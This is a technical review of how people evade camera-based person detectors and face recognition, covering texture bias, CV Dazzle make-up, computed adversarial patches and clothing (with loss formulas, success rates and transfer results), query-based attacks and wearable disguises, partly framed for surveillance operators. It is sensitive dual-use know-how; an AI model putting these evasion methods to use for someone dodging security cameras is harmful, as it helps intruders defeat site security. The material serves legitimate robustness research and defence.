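The dispute began with *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). It tested convolutional networks, which pass small filters over a picture, on images that gave one thing the surface texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of clocks. People mostly named the shape. Networks such as ResNet-50 chose the texture in 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). If detectors also favor texture, covering the surface of a body should do more to evade them than changing its outline.

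*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argued that the test was unfair. The texture filled the background as well as the object, and the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, and 83% when they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up small contours, it kept only 28%, while humans kept 76%. The network seemed to depend on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel.

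Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) replied in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that shuffling 36 pieces may simply do more damage than smoothing. They measured damage by how well simple image statistics still separate the categories, using the formula 1 − J(altered) / J(original), where J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. They then compared blurring, which removes texture, with warping, which distorts shape, at equal damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that these networks rely more on texture than on shape. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, generally held up better under both.

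The usual score for shape bias adds to the confusion because it measures only the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20% right, although the second is far better at using both.

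All of these experiments used classifiers, which name the main object in a picture, so they are only indirect evidence about detectors, which search a whole scene for people. Still, both sides attribute the older networks' answers largely to small-scale detail, and a network that can still classify a picture cut into nine shuffled pieces cannot depend much on the overall figure. Operators should therefore not assume that a detector relies on the shape of the whole body, as a guard does. The posture results are consistent with this, because kneeling folds and hides many small contours as well as changing the overall figure.

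An object's surroundings also affect how models classify it. *Visual Anagrams* reports that models chose the shape more often once the conflicting texture was gone from the background, although the shape itself had not changed. An evader can use the background more directly by matching it. *Foreground Detection in Camouflaged Scenes* (Li, Florencio and colleagues, 2017) describes an intruder who dresses to resemble the background as a particular problem for video surveillance. Even models built to find camouflaged objects still have trouble with matching textures. The one presented in *Look Where Camouflage Breaks* (2026) failed to separate a pipefish from a rock of similar texture, and also missed a target because of a more colourful striped object nearby. This kind of camouflage also fools people, so a guard may do no better than the software.

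### CV Dazzle and the Viola–Jones face detector

In 2010 Adam Harvey, then a student at New York University, designed make-up and hairstyles that stopped a widely used face detector from finding faces that people could still see. He called the project CV Dazzle, after the bold patterns painted on ships in the First World War. It is the clearest case of evasion by reasoning, because anyone could read how the detector worked.

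*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a face detector that slides a window over the picture at many positions and sizes. In each window, it adds up the brightness inside neighbouring rectangles and subtracts one sum from the other. The first comparison selected in training is between the eyes and the upper cheeks, since the eyes are usually darker. The second is between the eyes and the bridge of the nose.

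Each feature casts a vote, and a window passes a stage if the weighted votes for "face" reach that stage's threshold. The full detector has 38 stages with 6,061 features in total, and the first stage has only one feature. The detector rejects a window at the first stage it fails. This made it very fast, because it could dismiss most windows after about ten features.

The same design made the detector fragile. Suppose each stage passes 99.5% of real faces and the stages fail independently. The full 38-stage cascade then finds 0.995³⁸, or 83%, of faces. If make-up reduces the pass rate at one stage to 10%, the cascade finds only about 8%, even if the rest of the face looks ordinary. The detector was also trained on only 4,916 faces, all upright and seen from the front.

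Harvey used a search program to find the images that the detector scored as most face-like. They had dark eye regions, an evenly light nose bridge, and left-right symmetry. His designs used hair and make-up to reverse some of these contrasts. DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines* explained that ordinary eye make-up has the opposite effect, because it darkens an area that is already dark in the pattern the detector matches.

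In *CV Dazzle*, Harvey reports testing five looks against four versions of the detector from OpenCV, a free software library. The looks blocked detection in 19 of the 20 combinations. He used still photographs with passport-style lighting and poses, and warns that overhead light would change the shadows and therefore the result.

One design could work in so many places because the systems shared the same detector files and, again, had no secret key that differed from one system to the next. Harvey writes in *HyperFace* that breaking one profile meant breaking it everywhere. Viola–Jones stayed in use for a long time, and *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* (2016) still called it the most common algorithm for face detection. Harvey believes that security systems had dropped it by about then, and since 2016 he has advised against using his first five looks.

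Later face detectors are neural networks. They don't apply a fixed series of contrast tests that can each reject a face, so evidence from one part of the face can make up for what is missing in another. In *Computer Vision Dazzle Camouflage* (2020), an archived version of his project page, Harvey suggests another reason the looks are less effective against these detectors: photographs of them have probably ended up in training data, so networks have learned to detect faces with such make-up. Noever and McKee (2024), in *Novel AI Camera Camouflage*, confirmed that a commercial face detector still found the face behind several well-known styles of face paint, including CV Dazzle.

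Harvey designed two new looks against neural networks in 2020, but his table of results covers only the first five looks. He regards CV Dazzle as a strategy that has to change with each algorithm, so an operator who hears that face paint "works" should ask which detector it worked on and when.

### Decoys and military vehicles

An evader can also put the features a detector responds to in the wrong place. Harvey's HyperFace is a textile pattern full of shapes that Viola–Jones detects as faces. Harvey describes it as a decoy for that one algorithm and says it does not make the wearer invisible. Decoys can also arise by accident. *OpenPose* lists statues and animals as frequent causes of false detections.

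The same reasoning applies to automatic target recognition, software that finds military vehicles in camera images. To fool the software, a dummy tank needs only the features that the software learned, and a net or a coat of paint could hide those features on a real tank. Well-documented public tests of these tricks are hard to find, so how well they work is largely unknown.

The closest test, from 2024, concerns a different attack. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, trained the detector YOLOv3 on video of nine military and civilian vehicles. With full access to the detector, they computed a faint overlay for the whole picture that changed no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. An overlay computed only from vehicles at 1,500 metres cut the detector's mean average precision (mAP) by a median of more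 than 95% at the other distances. An attacker would need access to the camera or its video stream to use the overlay, so the result does not apply to paint or decoys in the field.

Each training video shows a vehicle driving round the same 100-metre circle at about 16 km/h. A detector trained only on these videos would have learned about vehicles roughly as the Squad X system learned about people, and would have no examples of a vehicle parked under a net.

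### Would more varied training data close the gap?

The case for more data is that the known gaps have often shrunk when training improved. Burgert and colleagues found that a modern training method raised the accuracy ResNet-50 kept when local shape was scrambled, from 28% to 62%, without changing the network's design. After Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained YOLOv12-S further on pedestrian pictures, the effect of a hidden left ankle fell from 33 points to 21. Cascade R-CNN, which had the smallest gaps, came from a project that trains first on large, diverse datasets and then on pedestrians. Where real examples are scarce, developers can make artificial ones, as *Expecting the Unexpected* (2017) did for unusual pedestrians. Training on pictures of gymnasts, for example, might help a detector recognise someone who somersaults towards it.

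But more footage does not always yield more unusual examples, because developers often let software label their pictures and discard those it is unsure about. Agarwal and colleagues examined such a filter, and four checks suggested that kneeling and bending people passed it only 0.26 to 0.66 times as often as others. If such people make up 5% of the footage and pass half as often as others, they make up only 2.6% of the training set, however many hours the developer records. The researchers propose keeping a picture for detector training whenever the box around the person is right, even if the software can't work out the pose. They have not yet tested whether this improves detection.

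Training a program to handle one case better can also make it worse at others. When the developers of OpenPose added more rotated pictures to the training data, the program seemed to do better on upside-down people, but its overall accuracy fell by about 5%. The extra training that helped YOLOv12-S with hidden ankles raised its overall miss rate from 20% to 23% at a threshold of 0.25. It also doubled the gap between people seen from the side and from behind, from 4 points to 8.

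The more basic objection is that evaders choose their disguise after the detector has been trained. Suppose a detector finds 95% of people in ordinary postures and 50% of people who crawl, and that 2% of the people in the test pictures are crawling. Its average recall is 94%, but an evader who knows that crawling helps will crawl every time and go undetected half the time. If the developer adds crawling people to the training data, the evader can try a blanket, a wheelie bin or an open umbrella. Scharre makes the same point about war, where the other side keeps adapting.

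No amount of training data would help a system detect people in some disguises. A closed box looks the same in a still picture whether or not someone is inside. If the developer labels boxes as people, the system will raise an alert for every delivered box.

More varied data helps by removing the easiest tricks, which a passing thief will try first, but other easy tricks may remain. The warehouse operator should therefore ask the supplier for recall by posture and by how much of the body is hidden, with the number of people in each group, since a single average would hide how often the system misses a crawling thief. The staff who test the fence at night should keep separate counts for walking, crawling, and moving behind or under objects in the yard. They should include some ordinary walking on the same night as a control, which the accounts of the Marines' game lack.

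## Evasion with patterns computed against a detector

Someone who has a detector's weights can calculate what will fool it, rather than guessing as the Marines had to, because the weights determine how the confidence score changes when any pixel changes. The evader does not need to understand what the detector has learned, and the resulting pattern often means nothing to a person.

### From weights to a pattern

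A toy detector takes only 100 pixels as input, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum z, called the logit, into a confidence score of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score of 0.90 corresponds to a logit of 2.20.

Suppose each weight is either +0.5 or −0.5. The evader darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.05 and brightens all the others by 0.05. Each change lowers the logit by only 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, but all 100 together lower it by 2.5, to −0.30, and the score drops to about 0.42. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the person.

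Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They typically move the logit by 0.025 × √100 = 0.25, which leaves the score between about 0.88 and 0.92. The effect of computed changes grows with the number of pixels, while the effect of random changes grows only with the square root of that number, so the ratio between them is 10 to 1 for 100 pixels and 1,000 to 1 for a million.

A printed patch covers only part of the picture, but it can change each pixel there as much as the printer allows. In the toy detector, shifting 10 pixels by 0.5 each lowers the logit by 2.5, the same as shifting all 100 pixels by 0.05 each.

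A real detector has many layers between the pixels and the score, so no single weight belongs to a pixel. An attacker instead uses the gradient, which lists, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one pass from the score back to the picture. Developers use the same procedure to adjust a network's weights during training, but an attacker leaves the weights fixed and uses it to change the picture.

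In a deep network, the gradient accurately predicts the effect of only small changes to the picture, so attackers usually take a small step, recompute the gradient, and repeat this many times. The fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes just one step, making each pixel brighter or darker by the same amount, whichever increases the model's error. They tried it on a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s and was linear, which makes the calculation exact. Shifts of a quarter of the brightness range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

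### The first patch against person detection

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) presented the first patch computed to hide people from a detector. It was about 40 cm square, and a person held it in front of their body on a piece of cardboard. Earlier attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which look much alike, whereas this patch had to work on people who differ in build, clothing and posture.

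The researchers ran the detector YOLOv2 on photographs and pasted the current pattern onto the middle of each person it found. They then ran the detector again and used the gradient to improve the pattern. Nobody had to label the photographs, because the detector located the people. Thys and colleagues point out that an attacker could use footage of the place they want to enter, which would presumably work better than general photographs. A public live stream of a site could therefore help an evader prepare.

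The computer searched for the pattern with the lowest total of three terms:

L = L_obj + β·L_tv + α·L_nps

L_obj, the detection score, is the highest objectness score YOLOv2 gives to any box in the picture. A box's objectness score is YOLOv2's estimate of the probability that the box contains any object. If a pattern suppresses only the 0.92 box of the woman in the station hall, the software will keep her duplicate 0.88 box instead. L_obj uses the highest score because repeatedly lowering whichever score is currently highest eventually brings them all down.

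L_tv is the smoothness term, or total variation. For each pixel p of the pattern, it measures the difference from the pixel below and the pixel to the right:

L_tv = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

The smoothness term is zero for a plain area and high for fine speckle, which a camera cannot resolve from a distance. If a person 170 cm tall is 200 pixels high in the image, a 40 cm patch is 47 pixels wide. If they are only 50 pixels high, the patch is 12 pixels wide, and each pixel averages the colours of a square more than 3 cm across. The smoothness term alone only favours gradual transitions. Bagley and colleagues tried to make their patches survive this averaging by also grouping pixels into larger areas of a single colour with sharp edges.

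L_nps, the printability term or non-printability score, adds up the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest colour the printer can produce. If the nearest match for a pure screen green of (0, 1, 0) is (0.1, 0.7, 0.3), that pixel adds √(0.1² + 0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.44.

The weights α and β set the balance, and the researchers chose them by trial. If they are too high, the result is a smooth, printable picture that does not fool the detector. If they are too low, the pattern may work well on a screen but lose its effect in print.

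Thys and colleagues tested several versions by pasting them onto people in photographs they had not used to compute the patterns. The table gives recall at a threshold of 0.4.

| Pattern on the person | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Computed to lower the "person" class score | 77.6% |
| Computed to lower class score × objectness | 39.3% |
| Computed to lower objectness | 26.5% |

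Recall on the clean photographs is 100% because the detector's own results on them served as the reference. The best patch lowered recall by about 61 percentage points more than noise did. One of the patches computed to lower both scores ended up looking like a teddy bear, and the detector classified it as one.

The printed patch also seemed to work on video, but the researchers give no success rate for it. It had to be in the right place on the body, and it transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

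The result is now mainly of historical interest. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2019 patch against YOLOv5 on digital images and measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 12.6%, about the same as random camouflage clothing (12.8%). Repeating the patch over the whole outfit raised the ASR to 62.1%. An operator using YOLOv5 can largely discount the single patch, but not clothing covered with the same pattern.

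Later researchers also changed what the pattern attacks. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that other parts of a detector can compensate when an attack lowers only one score. They therefore also penalise boxes that match the person's true position, and pairs of high-scoring boxes that overlap. They intend the last penalty to disrupt non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. But the penalty falls as boxes move apart, which would make that step keep more of them. It may help mainly because it is also multiplied by the boxes' confidence scores, so reducing the penalty lowers those scores too.

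### Expectation over transformation

A pattern computed for one exact view can fail when the person turns slightly or a cloud passes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by including the variation in the calculation, a method they call expectation over transformation. Applied to a patch, it looks for the pattern p that gives the lowest average score:

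minimise over p: E_{t∼T} [ s(t(p)) ]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a combination of scale, rotation and lighting, and T is the range of transformations the attacker expects. s is the score the detector gives the person wearing the transformed pattern, and E stands for the average. The computer can't try every t, so at each step it draws some at random and averages their gradients. Each transformation must be differentiable for this to work. Thys and colleagues used random scaling, noise, changes in brightness and contrast, and rotations of up to 20 degrees.

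Suppose one pattern lowers the score to 0.05 from the front but leaves it at 0.90 from an angle, while another lowers it to 0.30 in both views. The averages are 0.475 and 0.30, so the method selects the second pattern, which hides its wearer in both views at a threshold of 0.5.

Athalye and colleagues wanted a classifier to output a particular wrong class, so their version maximises the average log-probability of that class, minus a penalty for visible change. They 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier classified it as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong class in 16, and as a turtle in 2. The same classifier had consistently recognised an ordinary printed turtle. It classified a printed baseball as the intended espresso in only 59% of photographs.

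A pattern that has to work under a wider range of transformations generally has to change an object's appearance more, so it tends to be more conspicuous. It can also fail from one direction while its average score stays low. Scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 from four directions average 0.30, which counts as better for the attacker than a steady 0.35, even though the detector finds the person from the fourth direction. A camera placed at an unusual height or angle may also capture a view that the attacker never included.

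### From cardboard to clothing

Clothing creases as its wearer moves, and scaling and rotating a flat picture does not reproduce this. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, filmed people in T-shirts printed with a checkerboard and tracked how its corners moved. From this they calculated how far every other point on the shirt had shifted, using a formula called a thin plate spline:

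Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σ cᵢ · U(‖p̂ᵢ − p‖), with U(r) = r² log r

Here φ and ψ are the coordinates of the point p. The first three terms shift, stretch or skew the whole pattern, and the sum adds a local bend around each corner p̂ᵢ. The researchers applied random distortions of this kind to the pattern while improving it. They also printed 960 colour samples and fitted a formula that predicts how each screen colour will look on fabric. This formula replaced the printability term.

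Modelling the fabric's folds raised the attack success rate (ASR) against YOLOv2 from 48% to 74% in digital tests and from 37% to 57% on real T-shirts. A patch made with the method of Thys and colleagues reached 18% on real T-shirts. The digital test counted a frame only if the detector still found a normally dressed person in it, which excludes frames where the detector failed for other reasons. However, the detection threshold was 0.7, so many of the successes might not hold at a lower one.

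The shirt worked well only up to about 4 metres and within 20 degrees of facing the camera. The attack success rate fell to 32% when the wearer sat down, because part of the pattern was hidden. Patterns computed for one detector and tested on another reached only 10–13% in the digital test. Xu and colleagues then computed a pattern against two detectors, giving more weight at each step to whichever detector it was fooling less. This pattern reached 53% on YOLOv2 and 47% on Faster R-CNN, so it worked on both, but less well on each than a pattern computed for that detector alone.

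A camera beside or behind the wearer sees only part of the printed patch, or none of it. Repeating the patch all over the garment is not enough, because the camera may still see only pieces of several copies. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) made a texture called AdvTexture, any piece of which should work. They treated the pattern as if its left edge were joined to its right and its top to its bottom. At each step, the computer cut out a piece at a random position and adjusted it to better evade the detector.

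In a digital test on YOLOv2, random pieces of the repeated 2019 patch lowered average precision only to 0.83, while random pieces of AdvTexture lowered it to 0.36. The researchers then had clothes made and filmed three people wearing them while turning in a circle 2 metres from the camera. Averaged over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, the attack success rate was 89% for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt, compared with 9% for clothes in random colours. The amount of visible fabric matters, and the effect was also weaker from the side, where the camera sees less of it.

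AdvTexture is garish enough to attract a guard's attention. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) therefore restricts the search to patterns that look like ordinary camouflage. Its method, AdvCaT, scatters coloured points over the fabric and gives each spot the colour of a nearby point, so moving the points changes the shapes of the blotches. Always choosing the nearest point's colour would provide no useful gradient, so AdvCaT gives each colour a probability that falls smoothly with distance from points of that colour.

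They computed the pattern on a 3D model of a dressed body, bending the model and its clothes at random. Real clothes made this way had an attack success rate of 85.9% against Faster R-CNN, compared with 19.3% for clothes computed without the bending and 0% for random camouflage. When 93 people rated how natural the shirts looked on a scale from 1 to 7, the computed camouflage averaged 4.89 and two ordinary patterns averaged 5.05 and 6.08, so a guard may well see nothing odd about it. In digital tests, the pattern made for Faster R-CNN had a success rate of 92% against the closely related Mask R-CNN but only 23% against YOLOv3.

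The same paper casts doubt on some of the earlier success rates. The next table shows how the ASR against Faster R-CNN changed in digital tests when the researchers relaxed the usual IoU limit of 0.5.

| Pattern on the clothes | IoU at least 0.5 | IoU at least 0.1 | IoU at least 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Repeated 2019 patch | 86.0% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| AdvTexture | 99.98% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
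| AdvCaT | 99.5% | 99.2% | 95.2% |

AdvTexture was almost perfect by the usual measure, but the detector still nearly always drew a badly placed box that at least touched the person. The warehouse system raises an alert for any person box inside the fence, so it would have caught almost everyone wearing this texture. AdvCaT removed the boxes altogether, so it is much more dangerous for that operator.

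AdvTiles (Wang and colleagues, 2026) also produces camouflage, but builds it from small square tiles. The method adjusts the shapes in each tile and chooses where to put it, with a penalty when neighbouring edges don't match. This gives finer control than moving coloured points, and each tile keeps its effect when others are creased or hidden. The researchers computed the pattern on a 3D model of a person under varied lighting, in front of street scenes in sun, rain, dusk and darkness.

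The attack success rate averaged 86.2% across the tested detectors. Against YOLOv5 it was 97.5%, compared with 73.6% for AdvCaT. With real clothes, the rate stayed above 90% at most viewing angles. A pattern computed on YOLOv8 reached 76% on YOLOv5 and 63% on YOLO26, a detector released in 2026, so transfer between detectors has improved considerably since the first adversarial T-shirts.

The advantage of AdvTiles over older methods is partly a matter of appearance. When Wang and colleagues repeated AdvTexture over the whole outfit, as its makers intended, it reached 96.9% in the same test, almost as high as AdvTiles. Their comparison by distance, which leaves out these full-coverage versions, shows how the effect fades farther from the camera. At 3 metres, the ASR was 95.9% for AdvTiles and 16.8% for random camouflage. At 9 metres, it was 60.8% and 32.2%, so the benefit of computing the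 pattern shrank from 79 percentage points to 29. Many surveillance cameras have to detect people much farther away than 9 metres.

Cameras on poles are also difficult to evade because they look down on people and follow them for many frames. In 2026, researchers working on roadside cameras computed clothing patterns for this high angle, using a method that rewarded long unbroken runs of missed frames. In physical tests against YOLOv5, the patterns had an attack success rate (ASR) of 74.8%, and the average confidence score fell from 84% to 39%. Because the average was still 39%, a lower detection threshold would probably detect some of the people YOLOv5 missed.

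A defence may weaken patterns like these, although *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* describes clothes that overcame several.

### Why these patterns exist

The toy detector suggests that many small contributions add up because the score is close to a weighted sum. The success of the fast gradient sign method supports this, because the method takes a single straight step, which would rarely work if the score changed direction unpredictably.

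*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the idea more directly. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions and act as an exact weighted sum within each one. If the linear explanation were strictly true, a picture and its altered version would lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This refutes the strict version of the explanation but not a looser one, because a network's output can still change steadily in one direction along a path that crosses many regions.

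Goodfellow and colleagues argued that near-linearity also explains why separately trained models share weaknesses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) instead propose that networks learn features from the training data that do predict the right answer but are easy to reverse. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let f(x) be the strength of a feature in picture x. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture. Ordinary training selects features for usefulness, regardless of robustness, so a network will use features that aren't robust whenever they help it predict the class.

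In their main experiment, they took a picture of, say, a dog, altered it slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set with ten classes, choosing the new labels at random, so the pictures looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network only on these pictures. It classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

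Traces of robust features might have leaked into the random version. In a stricter version, every dog got the same wrong label, so the features that people can see consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right. It can only have learned this from the tiny alterations, which must contain real information about the classes.

This is a good explanation of why attacks transfer between models, because models trained on similar data will learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the relabelled pictures. The networks that learned more from these pictures tended to be more vulnerable to attacks computed on the original network.

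*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of the features that attacks exploit are small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with ones people would recognise. Exploited features do not explain every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers have built some that use no such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights.

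Retraining a detector on the same data should remove a bug, but the new model will probably learn the same fragile features again, so an operator considering retraining would want to know which of the two an attack exploits. This difference might explain why, in tests by Winter and colleagues, one attack largely failed on a second copy of YOLOv3 while a newer one worked even on a different detector, though the tests were not designed to show this.

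Those experiments used faint changes to whole pictures. A patch is visible and covers only part of a person, so it also has to outweigh the evidence from the rest of the body. Suppose a detector adds 1.2 for a head, 1.5 for legs and 1.0 for an ordinary torso, and subtracts 1.5. The logit is 2.2, which gives a score of 0.90. If a pattern on the chest changes the torso's contribution from 1.0 to −3, the logit falls to −1.8 and the score to 0.14, even with the head and legs in full view. Ordinary clothes would hardly ever produce a value like −3, so the detector does not learn to limit such values in training.

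The teddy bear is the most vivid evidence for this account. The results for the dress and the skirt also fit it, as does a test in which Xu and colleagues covered part of the T-shirt with a hand and found that the attack could fail once enough of the shirt was hidden. A patch can also affect the detection of objects it doesn't cover. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch that makes the detector miss every object in an image, wherever in the image the attacker places it.

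The three explanations are compatible. The one based on strong local evidence is the most useful for choosing a defence against patterned clothing, because it suggests limiting how much any one area of the image can contribute. However, it has had the least direct testing, and the most effective patch of 2019 did not resemble any particular object.

### Searching without the gradient

An evader who can't see inside the model can still improve a pattern by trial and error, making small random changes and keeping those that lower the detector's score. It is more efficient to test several random changes and combine the results into an estimate of the gradient. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of a free software library for testing models, describes a component that makes this estimate from a set number of predictions.

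This method is difficult because it takes many attempts. The toy detector needs only 101 queries to reveal every weight, one for the original picture and one for each changed pixel. But a colour pattern of 300 × 300 pixels has 270,000 values, which is far too many to test one at a time at a fence and slow even on a computer. Attackers reduce the number of attempts by searching over fewer variables, such as the position and angle of a ready-made sticker. Wei and colleagues report that, in attacks on face recognition, searching for the position and the pattern together cut the number of queries from thousands to dozens.

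An evader can also learn more from an attempt if the system shows its confidence scores. If a change lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.70, an evader who sees the scores can tell that it helped, while one who sees only whether an alert goes off at a threshold of 0.5 learns nothing from that attempt. A camera app that displays a confidence score next to each box therefore makes the search much easier for anyone who buys the camera, and the guard at the warehouse has little use for the number.

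## Evading identification by face recognition

The patterns in the previous section hide a whole person from a detector. Someone who only wants to stay anonymous can let the software track them and even find their face, as long as it does not match that face to a picture on the watchlist.

### Similarity between two faces

The embedding that represents a face often has 512 numbers, but three are enough to show how matching works. Suppose the watchlist picture of the woman in the station hall has the embedding (2, 2, 1), and the camera's picture of her has (2, 1, 2). Many systems compare the two by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

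cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the numbers in pairs and adds the results: 2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2 = 8. Each embedding has a length of √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89. This is above the match threshold of 0.6, so the system sends an alert. The woman then puts on a disguise, which changes the camera's embedding to (−1, 2, 2). The similarity falls to (−2 + 4 + 2)/9 = 0.44, and the system sends no alert, even if the software found her face as easily as before.

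Other systems measure the distance between embeddings. If the software first scales every embedding to length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so a similarity of 0.5 is the same as a distance of 1, and both measures rank candidates in the same order. Thresholds still can't be compared between products. Charts in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), a NIST test of 152 algorithms, show thresholds of around 0.2 for one product and around 3,000 for another.

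An evader who has a recognition model can compute a pattern much as they would against a detector, using similarity in place of the confidence score. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) distinguish dodging attacks, in which the evader makes the disguised face as dissimilar as possible to their own, from impersonation attacks, in which they make it as similar as possible to someone else's. Dodging does not require the watchlist picture, because any clear photograph of the evader should have a similar embedding.

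The match threshold determines how much a disguise has to lower the similarity score. A disguise that lowers the woman's score from 0.89 to 0.65 fails at a threshold of 0.6 but works at 0.7.

### Missed faces, missed matches and wrong matches

A disguise can defeat face recognition in three ways. The face detector may miss the face, the software may compute an embedding that is too far from the stored one, or the embedding may be close to another person's. Suppose the watchlist also contains a stranger with the embedding (−2, 1, 2). Her similarity to the disguised woman is (2 + 2 + 4) / 9 = 0.89, so the system sends an alert with the stranger's name. If the stranger had not been on the list, the disguise would have caused no alert.

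These failures look different to an operator. The system leaves a missed face out of its count of faces seen, but counts a missed match as an ordinary passerby. A wrong match gives an officer a reason to look at the woman, even if they then dismiss the alert, so most evaders would prefer either of the other two failures.

### Disguises by designers who ignored the software

Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, tested what people can achieve without knowing how face recognition works. They asked six professional product designers to imagine something wearable that would get past it, and deliberately did not discuss what the software could do. The designers came up with 120 ideas in two hours. The researchers merged similar ideas, kept 50, and tested mock-ups on themselves in spring 2021 with several combinations of camera and recognition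 model. They counted an idea as successful only if it worked with every combination, and 19 of the 50 did.

Most make-up failed to prevent identification. Masks and false facial features also failed when they left the eyes and the bridge of the nose visible. The researchers concluded that this region was important for recognition and that the mouth and chin were not.

The researchers developed the successful ideas into seven disguises. Three were snoods, tubes of thin tights fabric pulled over the face and printed with lines, blobs or crosses. The other four were dusty safety goggles, glasses that shine light at the camera, a straw hat that floods the face with white light, and a cap that casts moving coloured lights on it. For the wearers' comfort, the researchers used weaker, visible light in the glasses instead of ultraviolet, and replaced a projected geometric pattern with the cap's coloured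 lights. They later called this focus on wearability a mistake.

Fourteen white participants first walked past cameras in three places. At a gate with a camera at face height, both recognition models identified everyone without a disguise and were still more than 70% accurate in seven of the ten disguised conditions (counting each of the three light-emitting disguises twice, on and off). The other two places were a hall with a camera high in the corner and a corridor with uneven spotlights and a camera above the door. In each, only one of the models was more than 70% accurate for undisguised faces. An evader may therefore gain as much from choosing the right entrance as from wearing a disguise.

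The main test took place at the gate, where the software worked best. It had 39 participants: 22 white, 9 brown (all from India) and 8 black (all from Nigeria). The researchers took two frames per second from each video and gave the video the name that came up most often. In 2023, they tried 54 combinations of face detectors, six recognition models and distance measures. In January 2024, they ran three newer models on the same videos. Finally, they tested one of these, QMagFace, after adding 3,000 strangers to the list of 39 names.

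The table gives each disguise's success rate, calculated as 100% minus the accuracy that Petrelli and colleagues report. Each cell lists the rates for white, brown and black participants, in that order.

| Disguise | 2023, best combination | 2024, best combination | 2024, QMagFace, 3,000 strangers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 11 / 12% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 5 / 0 / 12% |
| Snood with lines | 82 / 67 / 75% | 24 / 0 / 38% | 80 / 25 / 88% |
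| Snood with blobs | 67 / 67 / 75% | 10 / 11 / 50% | 70 / 25 / 62% |
| Snood with crosses | 52 / 44 / 50% | 5 / 0 / 0% | 32 / 25 / 25% |
| Dusty goggles | 60 / 56 / 57% | 32 / 11 / 62% | 76 / 89 / 88% |
| Hat with white light | 45 / 22 / 25% | 55 / 0 / 12% | 76 / 11 / 25% |
| Glasses with light | 41 / 11 / 38% | 27 / 0 / 12% | 43 / 0 / 25% |
| Cap with coloured light | 32 / 11 / 25% | 24 / 0 / 12% | 35 / 0 / 25% |

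The first two columns of results overstate how well the software would work in practice, because they use whichever combination did best for each disguise and group, while a real operator has to choose one combination in advance. Even so, the newer models were clearly better on the same videos, particularly against the snoods. The 2021 lab tests can't be used to trace this trend further back, because the researchers changed some of the disguises afterwards.

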